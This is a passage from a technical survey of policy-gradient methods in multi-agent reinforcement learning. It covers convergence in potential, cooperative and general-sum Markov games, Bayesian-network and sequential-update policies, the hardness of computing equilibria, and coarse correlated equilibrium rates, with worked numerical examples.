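At the optimum, $\pi(a)=e^{u_a/\tau}/Z$, where $Z$ is the sum of these exponentials. Under this policy, the update still changes every parameter by $\eta\tau(\log Z-1)$ at every step. In an example from Pattathil and colleagues, two actions have values −2 and −3, and $\tau=1$. The best regularised policy is about (0.73, 0.27), but both parameters keep falling by $2.69\,\eta$ per step. Programs often clip parameters to a fixed range to prevent overflow. If the limits are ±80 and $\eta=0.1$, both parameters reach −80 after about 300 steps, and the policy becomes (0.5, 0.5).

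The failure depends on how a program implements the natural gradient. The exact pseudo-inverse of the Fisher matrix gives a step whose entries sum to zero, and the parameters in this example would then converge. Without entropy regularisation, however, parameters diverge under any implementation whenever the policy approaches a deterministic one.

In the tabular case, a program could store the action probabilities and ignore the parameters, but with function approximation it must compute the policy from the parameters. If the parameters keep growing, the program eventually cannot recover the policy accurately or use the size of the parameter changes to decide when to stop training.

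The repair is to leave out the shared constant, so that the update becomes $\theta\leftarrow(1-\eta\tau)\theta+\eta u$. In a table, this produces exactly the same sequence of policies, but the parameters now converge to $u/\tau$, which is (−2, −3) in the example. For a zero-sum matrix game with payoff matrix $G$, Pattathil and colleagues add an optimistic prediction:

$$\bar\theta_{t+1}=(1-\eta\tau)\theta_t+\eta\,G\bar y_t,\qquad \theta_{t+1}=(1-\eta\tau)\theta_t+\eta\,G\bar y_{t+1}.$$

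Here $\bar y_t$ is the opponent's predicted policy. The opponent uses the same rule with the opposite sign, at the same time and with the same step size, so neither player has to update more slowly than the other or wait for it. Up to a constant factor, the squared distance of both players' parameters from their limits shrinks by a factor of $1-\eta\tau/2$ per step. Without prediction, the method also converges but needs a much smaller step size.

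The limit can still be large, because reaching an $\epsilon$-Nash equilibrium of the original game with $m$ actions requires $\tau=\epsilon/(8\log m)$. With four actions, payoffs up to 1 and $\epsilon=0.1$, the parameters can be as large as 111, which is beyond the clipping range in the example.

In Markov games, the players run this method in every state until it nearly converges, then update the Q-values and start again. This takes on the order of $1/((1-\gamma)^3\epsilon)$ steps, up to logarithmic factors, the same as value iteration with an inner loop.

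The results for log-linear policies are much narrower. In matrix games, Pattathil and colleagues assume that $d$ actions have linearly independent feature vectors and that all other actions have the zero vector. The policy can then adjust the probabilities of those $d$ actions freely but must give all the others equal probability. For parameterised Markov games, they use an in-class equilibrium, in which no player gains by switching to another policy in its class, though a player might still gain by leaving the class. For example, if the players in the 3-by-2 game with the single feature above have settled on row 2 and column 1, the row player can't gain noticeably by changing the feature's weight but would gain 0.04 by switching to row 3.

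### General-sum games with separate features

When each player uses features of only its own action, the total number of weights is the sum of the players' feature counts, and no player has to represent joint actions. The usual target in general-sum games is a coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE).

In a one-state game, the fixed-comparator argument behind Q-NPG leads directly to a CCE. If the features fit player $i$'s payoffs against every policy the others use during training, its average regret after $T$ steps is at most

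$$BW\sqrt{\frac{2\log|\mathcal A_i|}{T}},$$

and the average of the players' joint play approaches a CCE. With four actions and $B=W=1$, the regret is below 0.1 after 278 steps, however many players there are. A poor fit adds its average error to the bound.

With several states, the argument fails because the comparator's state distribution changes. In finite-horizon games, the players can work backwards from the last time step, holding the values of later steps fixed while they learn an earlier step. Chen and colleagues mention two works on independent function approximation in such games. Both works also handle exploration, but they bound regret, which does not imply that the players' current policies converge.

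### Acting on a summary of the past

A player that does not see the full state must act on its history of observations. Histories grow with every step, so in practice the player uses a summary, such as the last few observations. Summarizing produces an error of the same kind as the transfer error. If two histories have the same summary but their Q-values differ by $\Delta$, and the first occurs a fraction $p$ of the time, the best single estimate for both has a mean squared error of $p(1-p)\Delta^2$, which more data cannot reduce.

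Suppose two players share a reward. They gain 1 whenever they push a door together and lose 0.6 whenever the first player pushes. The second player pushes at every other time step. If the first player's summary does not record whether the current step is odd or even, pushing seems to be worth $0.5-0.6=-0.1$, so that player never pushes. With one more bit of memory, the first player would push only when the second does, and they would receive 0.2 per step on average.

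The shared reward makes this a potential game, but increasing the potential does not recover the information that the summaries leave out. At best, the players reach a point where no one gains by switching to another policy based on the same summaries. How much a summary loses also depends on the other players' policies. If the second player pushed at random half the time, the extra bit would be useless. A summary that is adequate early in training can therefore become inadequate once the other players learn to coordinate on something it leaves out.

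## Shared rewards and the best joint policy

When all players share one reward, the team's value is the potential, and the best joint policy maximises it. A central learner can reach that policy, but the theorems for independent learners guarantee only an equilibrium, which may be worse. In the game where both players earn 1 at (A, A) and 10 at (B, B), for example, independent learners may end at (A, A).

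Independent agents can play the best joint policy, because every MDP has a deterministic optimal policy and a deterministic joint policy is just one fixed action per agent in each state. But they can't mix (A, A) and (B, B) without sometimes mismatching, because that would require correlated actions. If a central learner moves probability $p$ from (A, A) to (B, B), the expected reward is $1+9p$, which rises with $p$. If two independent agents each play B with probability $p$, the expected reward is $1-2p+11p^2$, which falls until $p=1/11$ and only gets back to 1 at $p=2/11$. Restricting the agents to independent policies therefore creates a local maximum at (A, A) that the central learner doesn't face.

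### Letting agents see each other's actions

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Policy Gradient for Bayesian Network Policies in Markov Potential Games*, restore the missing correlation by letting agents observe some of the other agents' actions before they choose. A directed graph without cycles determines who observes whom. If $P_i$ is the set of agents that agent $i$ observes, called its parents, the joint policy is

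$$\pi(a\mid s)=\prod_{i=1}^n\pi_i(a_i\mid s,a_{P_i}).$$

A graph without links gives independent policies. In a fully connected graph, each agent observes every agent before it in the order, and the product of the agents' policies can represent any joint distribution.

Each agent has a separate softmax table for every combination of state and parents' actions. In the NPG update, the Fisher matrix now cancels the probability of the parents' actions as well as the state's visitation weight, which leaves

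$$\pi_{i,k+1}(a_i\mid s,a_{P_i})\;\propto\;\pi_{i,k}(a_i\mid s,a_{P_i})\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{\eta A_{i,k}(s,a_{P_i},a_i)}{1-\gamma}\Big).$$

The advantage $A_{i,k}$ averages over the agents that $i$ does not observe. An agent that knows its exact advantages therefore learns its reply to a rare action as fast as its reply to a common one.

The table shows this update in the two-action game when the second agent observes the first. Both agents initially choose B with probability 0.01 in every situation, and the step size is 0.1.

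| Step | First agent plays B | Second agent answers B with B | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.98 |
| 3 | 0.008 | 0.169 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 0.019 | 0.803 | 1.13 |
| 9 | 0.172 | 0.988 | 2.52 |
| 12 | 0.753 | 0.999 | 7.77 |
| 16 | 0.991 | 1.000 | 9.92 |

The second agent first learns to answer B with B, which makes B worthwhile for the first agent. Independent agents with the same start and step size would converge to (A, A). With sampled rewards, the second agent would initially see the first agent play B only once in a hundred rounds, so it would take much longer to learn this response.

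### From near-equilibrium to near-optimum

Observing the other agents does not by itself eliminate bad equilibria. If the first agent always plays A and the second would respond to B with A, neither gains by changing its policy alone. The second agent's poor response to B doesn't lower the reward because the first never plays B. Chen and colleagues therefore assume that every action has probability at least some $\nu>0$ throughout training, whatever the parents' actions.

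Under this assumption, near-equilibrium implies near-optimality in a fully connected network. Every combination of parents' actions occurs with at least some minimum probability, so an agent with a much better reply to any of them could gain by switching. In an approximate equilibrium, all advantages are therefore small. The advantage of a joint action is the sum of the agents' advantages in order, so no joint action can be much better than the current policy. The resulting lemma bounds the gap to the optimum by

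$$\frac{M(1-\nu^n)}{\nu^n(1-\nu)}$$

times the Nash gap, where $M$ is the largest inverse visitation weight of any state.

Suppose three agents receive a shared reward of 1 if they all choose B and 0 otherwise, and each independently chooses B with probability 0.1. Their average reward is 0.001. If one agent switched to always choosing B, the average would rise to 0.01, so the Nash gap is 0.009. The gap to the optimum is 0.999, which is 111 times as large. The lemma allows a factor of 1,110, ten times the actual ratio, because its proof uses only deviations that play the better action with probability $\nu$. Even without this slack, the factor grows exponentially with the number of agents.

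For the Nash gap itself, Chen and colleagues bound the mean over $K$ steps by

$$\frac{2M\phi_{\max}}{K\,\nu^{\kappa}(1-\gamma)}\Big(1+\frac{2\sqrt n\,(1+A_{\max})\,\phi_{\max}}{\nu\,\delta\,(1-\gamma)}\Big).$$

Here $\kappa$ is the largest number of parents of any agent, $\phi_{\max}$ bounds the potential per time step, and $\delta$ is the margin between an agent's best and second-best actions, as in the analysis of independent NPG by Sun and colleagues. The factor $1/\nu^\kappa$ appears because the probabilities of the parents' actions can change between steps. In a fully connected network $\kappa=n-1$, which together with the lemma gives a factor of $1/\nu^{2n-1}$ in the bound on the gap to the optimum. With $\nu=0.1$, this factor is 100,000 for three agents and a billion for five.

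With three agents, two actions each, one state, $\gamma=0$, rewards up to 1 and $\nu=\delta=0.1$, the bound guarantees a mean gap of 0.1 only after about 2.3 billion steps. A central learner that runs ordinary NPG on the eight joint actions needs at most 20 steps. The fully connected network also saves no memory, because the last agent's table has as many entries per state as there are joint actions. Sparse graphs need smaller tables and have a smaller exponent $\kappa$, but the theorem guarantees only an equilibrium for them.

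The assumptions behind the $1/K$ rate are also restrictive. The margin $\delta$ has to be positive at every joint policy, which excludes the game with (A, A) and (B, B), since the first agent's best action there depends on how the second replies. The proof uses the margin only at the policies that occur during training. But a positive margin makes NPG abandon inferior actions exponentially fast, so $\nu$ cannot stay above a fixed positive number indefinitely, and the bound becomes very large as the agents approach the optimum. In the run above, the second agent's probability of answering B with A is about $10^{-5}$ by step 16.

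### A weighted log barrier

A log barrier keeps the probabilities away from zero, but the one that works for independent policies causes trouble here. Chen and colleagues show this with three agents in a chain, where the second observes the first and the third observes the second. When the first agent plays some action with probability $10^{-6}$, the Fisher matrix divides the second agent's barrier term for that case by $10^{-6}$, which makes the update explode. They therefore weight each barrier term by how often the current policy produces that state and those parents' actions. The weight cancels, and the exponent in the update becomes

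$$\eta\Big(\frac{A_{i,k}(s,a_{P_i},a_i)}{1-\gamma}+\frac{\lambda}{\pi_{i,k}(a_i\mid s,a_{P_i})}-\lambda|\mathcal A_i|\Big).$$

From a uniform start and with small enough steps, every probability then stays above

$$\nu_\lambda=\frac{\lambda}{4\big(\lambda A_{\max}+1/(1-\gamma)^2\big)}.$$

For two actions, $\gamma=0.9$ and $\lambda=0.01$, this floor is $2.5\times10^{-5}$.

The convergence theorem with the barrier is much less useful than the floor. It replaces $\nu$ by $\nu_\lambda$ and adds a remainder that does not shrink with $K$ and, for every $\lambda$, exceeds the largest Nash gap the game can have. The formulas in Chen and colleagues' paper imply that this remainder grows as $\lambda$ goes to zero, although they write that it vanishes. It grows because $\nu_\lambda$ shrinks in proportion to $\lambda$ and appears in the denominator to a higher power than $\lambda$ does in the numerator.

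A better theorem seems possible, judging from the update. At a fixed point the exponent is zero for every action, so every advantage is at most $(1-\gamma)\lambda|\mathcal A_i|$, whatever the parents do. Adding these advantages in order shows that a fixed point of a fully connected network is within $n\lambda A_{\max}$ of the optimum. For three agents with two actions and $\lambda=0.01$, this bound is 0.06, and it contains no power of $\nu$. The calculation does not show how long the agents take to reach a fixed point. For ordinary policy gradient, Chen and colleagues report that earlier work proved convergence to the optimum in cooperative games with fully connected networks, first in the limit and later at a finite rate with a log barrier.

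Their theorem also extends to agents that each observe only a local part of the state. An agent then averages its advantage over everything it does not see. Let $\epsilon_{\text{po}}$ be the largest difference between this average and the advantage given the full state. The bound gains a term proportional to $\epsilon_{\text{po}}$ that more training cannot reduce. For three fully connected agents, the coefficient of $\epsilon_{\text{po}}$ is in the millions even at $\nu_\lambda=\bar\delta=0.1$, where $\bar\delta$ is the margin of the averaged advantages. The term disappears if other agents' local states have no effect on an agent's advantages.

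### Agents that update in turn

Sequential updates are a less drastic change. The agents still act independently, but during training they change their policies one after another, and each takes the earlier changes into account. The method rests on the same decomposition of the joint advantage:

$$A(s,a_1,\dots,a_n)=\sum_{m=1}^n A_m(s,a_1,\dots,a_{m-1},a_m).$$

The term $A_m$ measures how much agent $m$'s action adds, given the actions of the agents before it and averaged over the actions of the agents after it. *Heterogeneous Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Mirror Descent Policy Optimization* (2023) concludes that an agent that improves its own term also improves the joint advantage.

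*Trust Region Policy Optimisation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) turns this into an algorithm called HATRPO. It collects episodes under the current joint policy, estimates joint advantages with one shared critic and draws a random order of the agents. Each agent in turn takes an NPG step, with a limit on the KL divergence controlling its length. After each step, HATRPO multiplies the advantages by the ratio of that agent's new action probabilities to its old ones, so the next agent responds to the updated policies. A variant called HAPPO uses the update from proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits the policy change more simply.

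The two drivers who earn 1 when they choose different roads don't overshoot if they take turns updating. When the second driver responds to the first driver's new policy, their expected reward rises from 0.48 to 0.83 after one round and to more than 0.99 after two. The steps are as large as the ones that made the reward fall when both drivers updated together.

HATRPO guarantees monotonic improvement, meaning the team's return never falls from one round to the next. *Towards Human-Level Bimanual Dexterous Manipulation with Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that this guarantee requires neither identical agents nor a joint Q-function that splits into parts. But monotonic improvement does not move the agents away from (A, A). The advantage of (B, B) there is 9, made up of −1 for the first agent and +10 for the second. The first agent would have to accept a loss before the second could produce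 a gain, and reversing the order does not help.

*Local Optimization Achieves Global Optimality in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves a stronger result, that a version of multi-agent PPO with sequential local updates converges to the globally optimal policy at a sublinear rate. The key to the proof is a multi-agent version of the performance difference lemma. Sequential updates alone cannot explain the result, because independent policies that start near (A, A) would stay there in any order of updates. A global guarantee for all cooperative games therefore needs policies that can correlate the agents' actions.

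### Learning one critic over a network

Sometimes no agent observes the team's reward. In networked reinforcement learning, each agent receives a private reward, and the team wants to maximise the average. Agents can communicate only with their neighbours. Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2022), in *Sample and Communication-Efficient Decentralized Actor-Critic Algorithms*, study agents that all see the state but keep their actions and policies to themselves. Each round has three parts:

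1. **Critic.** Every agent keeps weights for a linear estimate of the team's value. It repeatedly averages them with its neighbours' weights and takes a TD step with its own reward. TD steps are linear in the reward, so the average of all the weights moves as if everyone had received the average reward.
2. **Average reward.** Every agent multiplies its reward by random noise to disguise it, and neighbours average the results several times. On a ring of six agents that weight themselves and their two neighbours equally, ten rounds of averaging leave less than 2% of the initial disagreement.
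3. **Actor.** Every agent takes a policy gradient step, using its estimates of the average reward and the team's value.

The method brings the expected squared gradient norm below $\epsilon$ using on the order of $1/\epsilon^2$ samples and $1/\epsilon$ rounds of communication, up to logarithmic factors, provided $\epsilon$ is no smaller than the linear critic's error allows. This matches the best rate known to Chen and colleagues for a central learner. But the method guarantees only a nearly stationary policy, which does not rule out (A, A), since (A, A) is also stationary.

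Their natural actor-critic version bounds the gap to the best policy in the class, using on the order of $1/\epsilon^3$ samples. The agents find the natural gradient by solving a least-squares problem together, exchanging one number per sample. In principle they could skip this exchange, because the joint Fisher matrix of independent policies is block diagonal, as Fox and colleagues showed.

The bound on the gap has an additional term $C_*\sqrt{\zeta}$. Here $\zeta$ is the worst mean squared error in fitting the joint advantage by a sum of terms that each depend on one agent's action, and $C_*$ measures how poorly the current policy covers the best one. The error is zero only if the agents' contributions add up. In the game with (A, A) and (B, B), suppose each agent plays B with probability 0.01. The best sum has a root mean squared error of 0.11, but $C_*$ is at least 100 because (B, B)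 occurs once in 10,000 rounds. The term is then at least 10.9, which is more than the true gap of about 9, so the theorem does not rule out agents remaining stuck. The theorem also assumes that the eigenvalues of the Fisher matrix stay above a positive constant, which fails when softmax policies become deterministic.

Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Coordinate in Multi-Agent Systems*, let neighbours average part of their policy parameters as well. Their agents also see each other's actions and learn a linear model of the average reward. Actor and critic update after every sample, with step sizes of order $T^{-3/5}$ and $T^{-2/5}$ for a run of $T$ steps, so the critic again learns faster. The convergence theorem again guarantees a stationary point. The mean squared gradient norm falls like $T^{-2/5}$, apart from approximation and sampling errors, so reaching $\epsilon$ takes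 order $1/\epsilon^{5/2}$ samples. The abstract gives a better order, $1/\epsilon^{3/2}$, which does not follow from this theorem.

Sharing parameters can still affect which equilibrium the agents reach. In an experiment by Zeng and colleagues, agents chose numbers from 0 to 7. They earned more for choosing numbers far from the middle and for each other agent that chose the same number. In the two best equilibria, all agents chose 0 or all chose 7. Agents that shared policy parameters converged faster and reached one of these equilibria more often than agents that shared only a critic or nothing. Sharing is less suitable when agents should act differently. With identical policies, the two drivers could never earn more than 0.5 on average.

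Dai, Mo and colleagues (2025), in *Distributed Neural Policy Gradient Algorithm for Global Convergence*, replace the linear critic with a neural network with one hidden layer, while neighbours still average their critics' parameters. They prove convergence to a stationary point and then global convergence. Each hidden neuron receives features of the state and only one agent's action, so the critic's output is a sum of terms that each depend on one agent's action. Such a sum cannot represent the rewards in the game with (A, A) and (B, B), however many neurons the network has. The stationarity theorem rules out such cases by assuming that a very wide network of this kind can represent the true Q-function of every policy during training. In a simulated robot path-planning task, the method came close to a centralised algorithm.

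### Policies that use only nearby states

In a large network, even observing the full state is impractical because the number of global states grows exponentially with the number of agents. *Global Convergence of Localized Policy Iteration in Networked Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Qu and colleagues, 2022) gives each agent a policy that depends only on the states of agents within $k$ links. In the paper's model, an agent's next local state depends on its own action and its neighbours' states, and its reward depends only on its own state and action.

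The agents alternate between evaluation and improvement, first using TD learning to estimate Q-functions that depend only on nearby states and actions. Each agent then combines its neighbours' estimates and repeatedly applies entropy-regularised multiplicative weights against its neighbours' current policies. The final gap to the best policy with access to the global state is of order $1/(k/2+1)^\mu$, where $\mu$ is larger when agents influence one another less and the entropy weight $\tau$ is higher. The number of samples depends on the size of the neighbourhoods, not that of the whole network.

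The guarantee is global, but entropy dominates the objective it covers. The theorem requires $\gamma<0.8$, weak influence between neighbours and a very large $\tau$. With rewards up to 1, two actions and $\gamma=0.5$, $\tau$ must be at least 725, where $\mu$ is still zero, and $\mu=1$ requires $\tau=1{,}450$. For ten agents at that $\tau$, the optimal policy makes no action more than about 0.012% more likely than another, so the agents choose almost uniformly at random and the guarantee implies little about their rewards.

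Much less entropy can remove a bad equilibrium. If the rewards at (A, A) and (B, B) are 0.1 and 1, the regularised objective has a single maximum for any $\tau$ above 0.275. Just above this value, independent agents choose B about 97% of the time at that maximum. Zhang and colleagues also found that their method performed well outside the theorem's conditions in a simulated spreading process, including with $\gamma$ above 0.8. They believe the limit on $\gamma$ is an artifact of the proof.

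## General-sum games

Under the direct parameterisation, every first-order stationary joint policy is a Nash equilibrium in any Markov game whose players visit every state. In a general-sum game, however, learning need not lead the players to such a policy, because there is no potential function that increases as they learn and no single equilibrium value against which to measure progress.

### Equilibria that repel the players

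In Shapley's game of matching and staying one number ahead, the only equilibrium is for both players to choose uniformly. Let $u$ and $v$ be the differences between the two players' action probabilities and $1/3$. Close to the equilibrium, a simultaneous gradient step is

$$u\leftarrow u+\eta v,\qquad v\leftarrow v+\eta Su,$$

where $S$ moves each entry to the next action. The matrix that multiplies $\eta$ has eigenvalues $\pm\frac12\pm\frac{\sqrt3}{2}i$. Two have real part $1/2$, so deviations in the corresponding directions grow by a factor of about $1+\eta/2$ per step. The other two have real part $-1/2$, so deviations in those directions shrink. The equilibrium is a saddle point, and players who start at a random point near it almost surely move away, however small their steps. In matching pennies both real parts are zero, which is why the players circle.

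The same problem affects every fully mixed equilibrium of a one-state game. Each player's payoff is linear in its own policy, so its gradient does not depend on that policy and the eigenvalues add up to zero. They cannot all have negative real parts, so the equilibrium cannot attract the players from every direction.

Mazumdar, Ratliff and colleagues (2019), in *Policy-Gradient Algorithms Have No Guarantees of Convergence in Linear Quadratic Games*, found saddle equilibria in a standard model from control theory. The state is a vector $z$ that all players influence through their controls $u_i$:

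$$z_{t+1}=Az_t+\sum_iB_iu_{i,t},\qquad u_{i,t}=-K_iz_t.$$

Player $i$ adjusts the matrix $K_i$ to minimise the expected sum of its own quadratic costs, $z_t^\top Q_iz_t+u_{i,t}^\top R_iu_{i,t}$. Policy gradient converges to the optimum when there is only one player. Mazumdar and colleagues prove that with several players, the stationary points are still exactly the Nash equilibria, provided that the starting states cover all directions. But if an equilibrium is a saddle point of the players' joint gradient dynamics, the players converge to it only from a set of nearby starting matrices with zero volume.

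Such games were easy to find. The search used a two-dimensional state and two players with one control each, and drew 1,000 random matrices $A$ for each setting of the other parameters. Depending on the setting, between none and about a quarter of the games had a saddle equilibrium. In one of them, the Jacobian of the players' cost gradients had eigenvalues 10.88, 2.02, −0.21 and −0.06 at the equilibrium. The players descend their costs, so the negative eigenvalues are the unstable ones. At the experiment's step size of 0.05, a small deviation along the eigenvector for −0.21 doubles about every 66 steps. The players started near the equilibrium, left it and settled into a cycle. Their average policies did not converge to the equilibrium either, although they do in matching pennies.

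This result rules out any guarantee that policy gradient converges locally in all general-sum linear-quadratic games, even with exact gradients and tiny steps. Estimated gradients or a critic would not help, because the players would still follow the same dynamics on average. Convergence is still possible in particular games and with other methods. Mazumdar and colleagues computed the equilibria with an iterative method that uses the full model. In zero-sum linear-quadratic games, no equilibrium can be a saddle of this kind, and they cite a proof that a projected form of policy gradient converges globally.

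### Equilibria that attract them

Some equilibria do attract the players. Giannou, Lotidis and colleagues (2022), in *On the convergence of policy gradient methods to Nash equilibria*, study when this happens in Markov games with finitely many states and actions. Let $v(\pi)$ collect all players' gradients at the joint policy $\pi$. They call an equilibrium $\pi^\star$ stable if

$$\langle v(\pi),\pi-\pi^\star\rangle<0$$

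for every other joint policy $\pi$ close to it, so that the players' joint direction points partly towards $\pi^\star$. A second-order condition on the derivatives of $v$ strengthens this by replacing the zero with $-\mu\|\pi-\pi^\star\|^2$ for some $\mu>0$.

Under the second-order condition, if the players start close enough to the equilibrium, their last iterate converges to it with probability as close to 1 as desired, provided the step sizes are small enough. The probability is below 1 because a run of unlucky gradient estimates can push the players out of the region of attraction. If the players estimate gradients with REINFORCE and gradually reduce their random exploration, their expected squared distance from the equilibrium falls like $n^{-1/2}$ over $n$ episodes, given suitable step sizes of order $1/n$. With unbiased gradient estimates of bounded variance, the rate is $1/n$. With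 exact gradients and a constant step size, the distance shrinks geometrically.

Giannou and colleagues knew of no equilibrium that meets the second-order condition without being strict, and no argument that rules one out. None exists when policies are tabular and every state is visited. Suppose player $i$ has two best actions in some state at equilibrium. While the other players keep their policies, any mixture of the two is also optimal, so player $i$'s value stays constant as it shifts probability between them. The inner product above is then zero along this line, and the equilibrium is not even stable. A stable equilibrium must therefore give each player a single best action in every state, which makes it strict. The theorems apply to the two meeting places in the game of the two friends, but not to any mixed equilibrium, and they apply to no equilibrium of Shapley's game.

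For strict equilibria, Giannou and colleagues prove a stronger result about a variant that sums all past gradients and projects only the total. The players reach the equilibrium exactly after finitely many episodes, again with high probability and from suitable starting points. This happens because a strict equilibrium is a corner of the set of policies, and the total eventually moves so far beyond that corner that no plausible amount of noise can bring it back. *Gradient play in stochastic games* had proved convergence in finitely many steps only for exact gradients.

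### Stationary equilibria are hard to compute

No algorithm can solve the global problem efficiently unless every problem in the class PPAD can be solved efficiently, which is widely believed to be false. PPAD is a class of search problems that always have a solution, and finding an approximate Nash equilibrium of a two-player, one-state game is among the hardest of them. *On the Complexity of Computing Markov Perfect Equilibrium in General-Sum Stochastic Games* (2021) proves that approximating an equilibrium from every state of a Markov game is PPAD-complete, so adding states does not take the problem out of the class.

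Coarse correlated equilibria (CCE) are easy to compute in one-state games. *The Complexity of Markov Equilibrium in Stochastic Games* shows that they are hard to compute in games with several states if the policy must be stationary, meaning that it depends only on the current state and not on the time. Daskalakis and colleagues show this using turn-based games, in which only one player's action matters in each state. This leaves no joint choice of actions to correlate, so a CCE is as hard to find as a Nash equilibrium.

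Their construction turns a circuit into a game. Each state has two actions, and the probability of one of them represents a number between 0 and 1. Small groups of states perform calculations on these numbers. For example, suppose the first player takes a certain action in state $v$ with probability $p$, and the second player receives 1 if that action is taken and 0 otherwise. In an earlier state, the second player chooses between moving to $v$ and taking a safe payoff worth half as much. It moves to $v$ if $p>1/2$ and takes the safe payoff if $p<1/2$, so its choice computes whether $p$ exceeds $1/2$. The full construction connects many such groups in loops, and an equilibrium must satisfy all of them at once. Finding circuit values that do so is PPAD-hard.

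The hardness theorem holds for two players, $\gamma=1/2$ and a fixed accuracy $\epsilon$, if an equilibrium requires that no player can gain more than $\epsilon$ by deviating, whatever the starting state. If the gains only have to be small on average over the starting distribution, the unconditional result requires an accuracy of order $1/|\mathcal S|$, and hardness at fixed accuracy depends on an unproven conjecture about PPAD. Farina and colleagues report that Yujia Jin, Vidya Muthukumar and Aaron Sidford also proved hardness for stationary CCE in turn-based games.

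These results rule out efficient algorithms for the general problem, even centralized ones that know the whole game. They are worst-case results about stationary policies, so they do not rule out fast convergence in special classes of games or to nonstationary policies.

### Independent learners cannot all avoid regret

In one-state games, players who keep their regret low reach a coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE). With several states, a player's regret is the difference between the total reward it received over $T$ episodes and the total the best fixed policy would have received against the policies the other players actually used. That fixed policy may depend on earlier events in the episode.

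*Hardness of Independent Learning and Sparse Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games* (Foster, Golowich and Kakade, 2023) proves that, unless PPAD problems can be solved efficiently, no polynomial-time algorithm can produce a sequence of independent, memoryless policies for two players such that both players' average regret vanishes. This holds even if a central computer knows the game and chooses both players' policies.

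The proof takes a one-state game whose Nash equilibria are hard to compute and lets the players repeat it many times within each episode. Suppose an algorithm finds $T$ pairs of policies with low regret, and the players use one of these pairs, chosen at random, for an episode. A player who deviates can watch the opponent for a while, work out approximately which policy it is using, and respond optimally for the rest of the episode. The observation takes only about $(\log T)/\epsilon^2$ rounds, which is a small fraction of the episode unless $T$ is exponential in the episode's length. Since regret is low, even this deviation gains almost nothing, so in some round one of the pairs must be close to a Nash equilibrium of the one-state game. Checking every pair in every state and round finds it.

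If policies have memory, players could punish anyone who deviates, and this argument could fail. Foster and colleagues add a third player who gives advice. In each round, the adviser names another player and an action. The adviser receives what that player would have gained by switching to the action, and the player loses the same amount. The adviser can always secure at least zero, so the others cannot punish it, and its advice exposes any play that is far from equilibrium. This extends the result to three players with memory, under a slightly stronger assumption about PPAD. It is not known whether the result also holds for two players with memory.

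A further theorem, which needs no computational assumption, states that if $m$ players do not know the game, any algorithm needs a number of queries exponential in $m$ to find a low-regret sequence, unless the sequence itself is exponentially long. In one-state games, by contrast, the regret bounds of standard methods do not grow with the number of players.

Low regret is still possible against a weaker standard, the best policy without memory. Foster and colleagues cite an algorithm whose total regret by this standard grows only like $T^{3/4}$ when all players use it, though it assumes a known game. They also use a two-round game to show how weak the standard can be. The opponent picks one of two actions at random and repeats it in the second round. The player earns $1/2$ if the opponent's first action is action 1, and another $1/2$ for matching the opponent in the second round. Every policy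 without memory earns $1/2$ on average, but a player that remembers its first reward can infer the opponent's action and match it, earning $3/4$ on average.

The other option is shared randomness. The players can spend the first $T^{2/3}$ episodes learning a CCE and then play it, using common random numbers to coordinate, which gives total regret of order $T^{2/3}$. For discounted games, Farina and colleagues list as open the related question of whether efficient learners can use stationary policies and have low regret compared with other stationary policies.

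### Coarse correlated equilibria that change over time

A CCE is easy to compute if the policies don't have to be stationary. In a game with $H$ time steps, each state at the last step is a one-state game that linear programming can solve. The values of these games determine the payoffs one step earlier, so the same method can be repeated backward to the first step. Discounted games reduce to this case because rewards far in the future hardly matter. With $\gamma=0.9$ and $\epsilon=0.1$, about 23 steps are enough, though the exact number depends on the scale of the rewards. The players need a table of action probabilities for each step, whereas a stationary equilibrium, which is hard to find, would need only one.

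If the game is unknown, the players also have to explore. Daskalakis and colleagues give an algorithm that learns a time-dependent CCE from order $H^{10}|\mathcal S|^3A_{\max}/\epsilon^3$ episodes, up to logarithmic factors, where $A_{\max}$ is the largest number of actions of any one player. It needs no central controller, but the players must share random numbers. Farina and colleagues report a later improvement to order $1/\epsilon^2$ and note that the best possible sample complexity is still unknown. V-learning, an earlier method in which each player runs a regret-minimising algorithm in every state, also avoids the exponential number of joint actions. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) points out that V-learning's output depends on the history of play.

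Policy optimisation can reach a CCE too. Zhang and colleagues, who compared immediate and smooth value updates in zero-sum games, also proved that in general-sum games an optimistic method with smooth value updates approaches a CCE with a gap of order $T^{-3/4}$, up to logarithmic factors. This was the first rate faster than $T^{-1/2}$ for policy optimisation in this setting.

The current policies need not converge. In such methods, the CCE is a mixture of all the policies from training. To play it, the players jointly draw a past iteration at each time step, no later than the one drawn at the previous step, and use its policies for that step. They need shared random numbers and must remember the last draw, so the mixture generally depends on more than the current state. The sequence of independent policies can have high regret even though this mixture is a good equilibrium, so the rate does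 not contradict Foster and colleagues' theorem.

Later work improved the rate to nearly $1/T$. *Near-Optimal Policy Optimization for Correlated Equilibrium in General-Sum Markov Games* (2024) proves a rate of $(\log T)^2/T$ for correlated equilibria, a stronger concept in which no player gains by disobeying the mediator even after hearing its recommendation. For CCE, *$\widetilde{O}(T^{-1})$ Convergence to (Coarse) Correlated Equilibria in Full-Information General-Sum Markov Games* (2024) has a bound of order

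$$\frac{nH^3\log A_{\max}\,(\log T)^5}{T}$$

for $n$ players. The logarithms matter here. Ignoring all other factors, $(\log T)^5/T$ becomes smaller than $T^{-3/4}$ only after about $10^{39}$ iterations.

Yorulmaz and Basar (2025), in *Near Optimal Convergence to Coarse Correlated Equilibrium in General-Sum Markov Games*, improve the convergence rate to $(\log T)/T$, which by the same comparison is smaller than $T^{-3/4}$ after about 5,500 iterations. They use optimistic multiplicative weights with a learning rate that adapts in each state. The learning rate falls when a player has done much better than every fixed action would have, which keeps past successes from dominating its policy. The bound grows with the number of actions as $(\log A_{\max})^2$, while the best bound they list for correlated equilibria grows as $A_{\max}^{2.5}$. For 100 actions, these factors are about 21 and 100,000.

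These fast rates are measured in iterations, not samples. In Yorulmaz and Basar's setting, each player learns the exact expected reward and transition probabilities for each of its actions, given the other players' current policies.

### When one player controls the transitions

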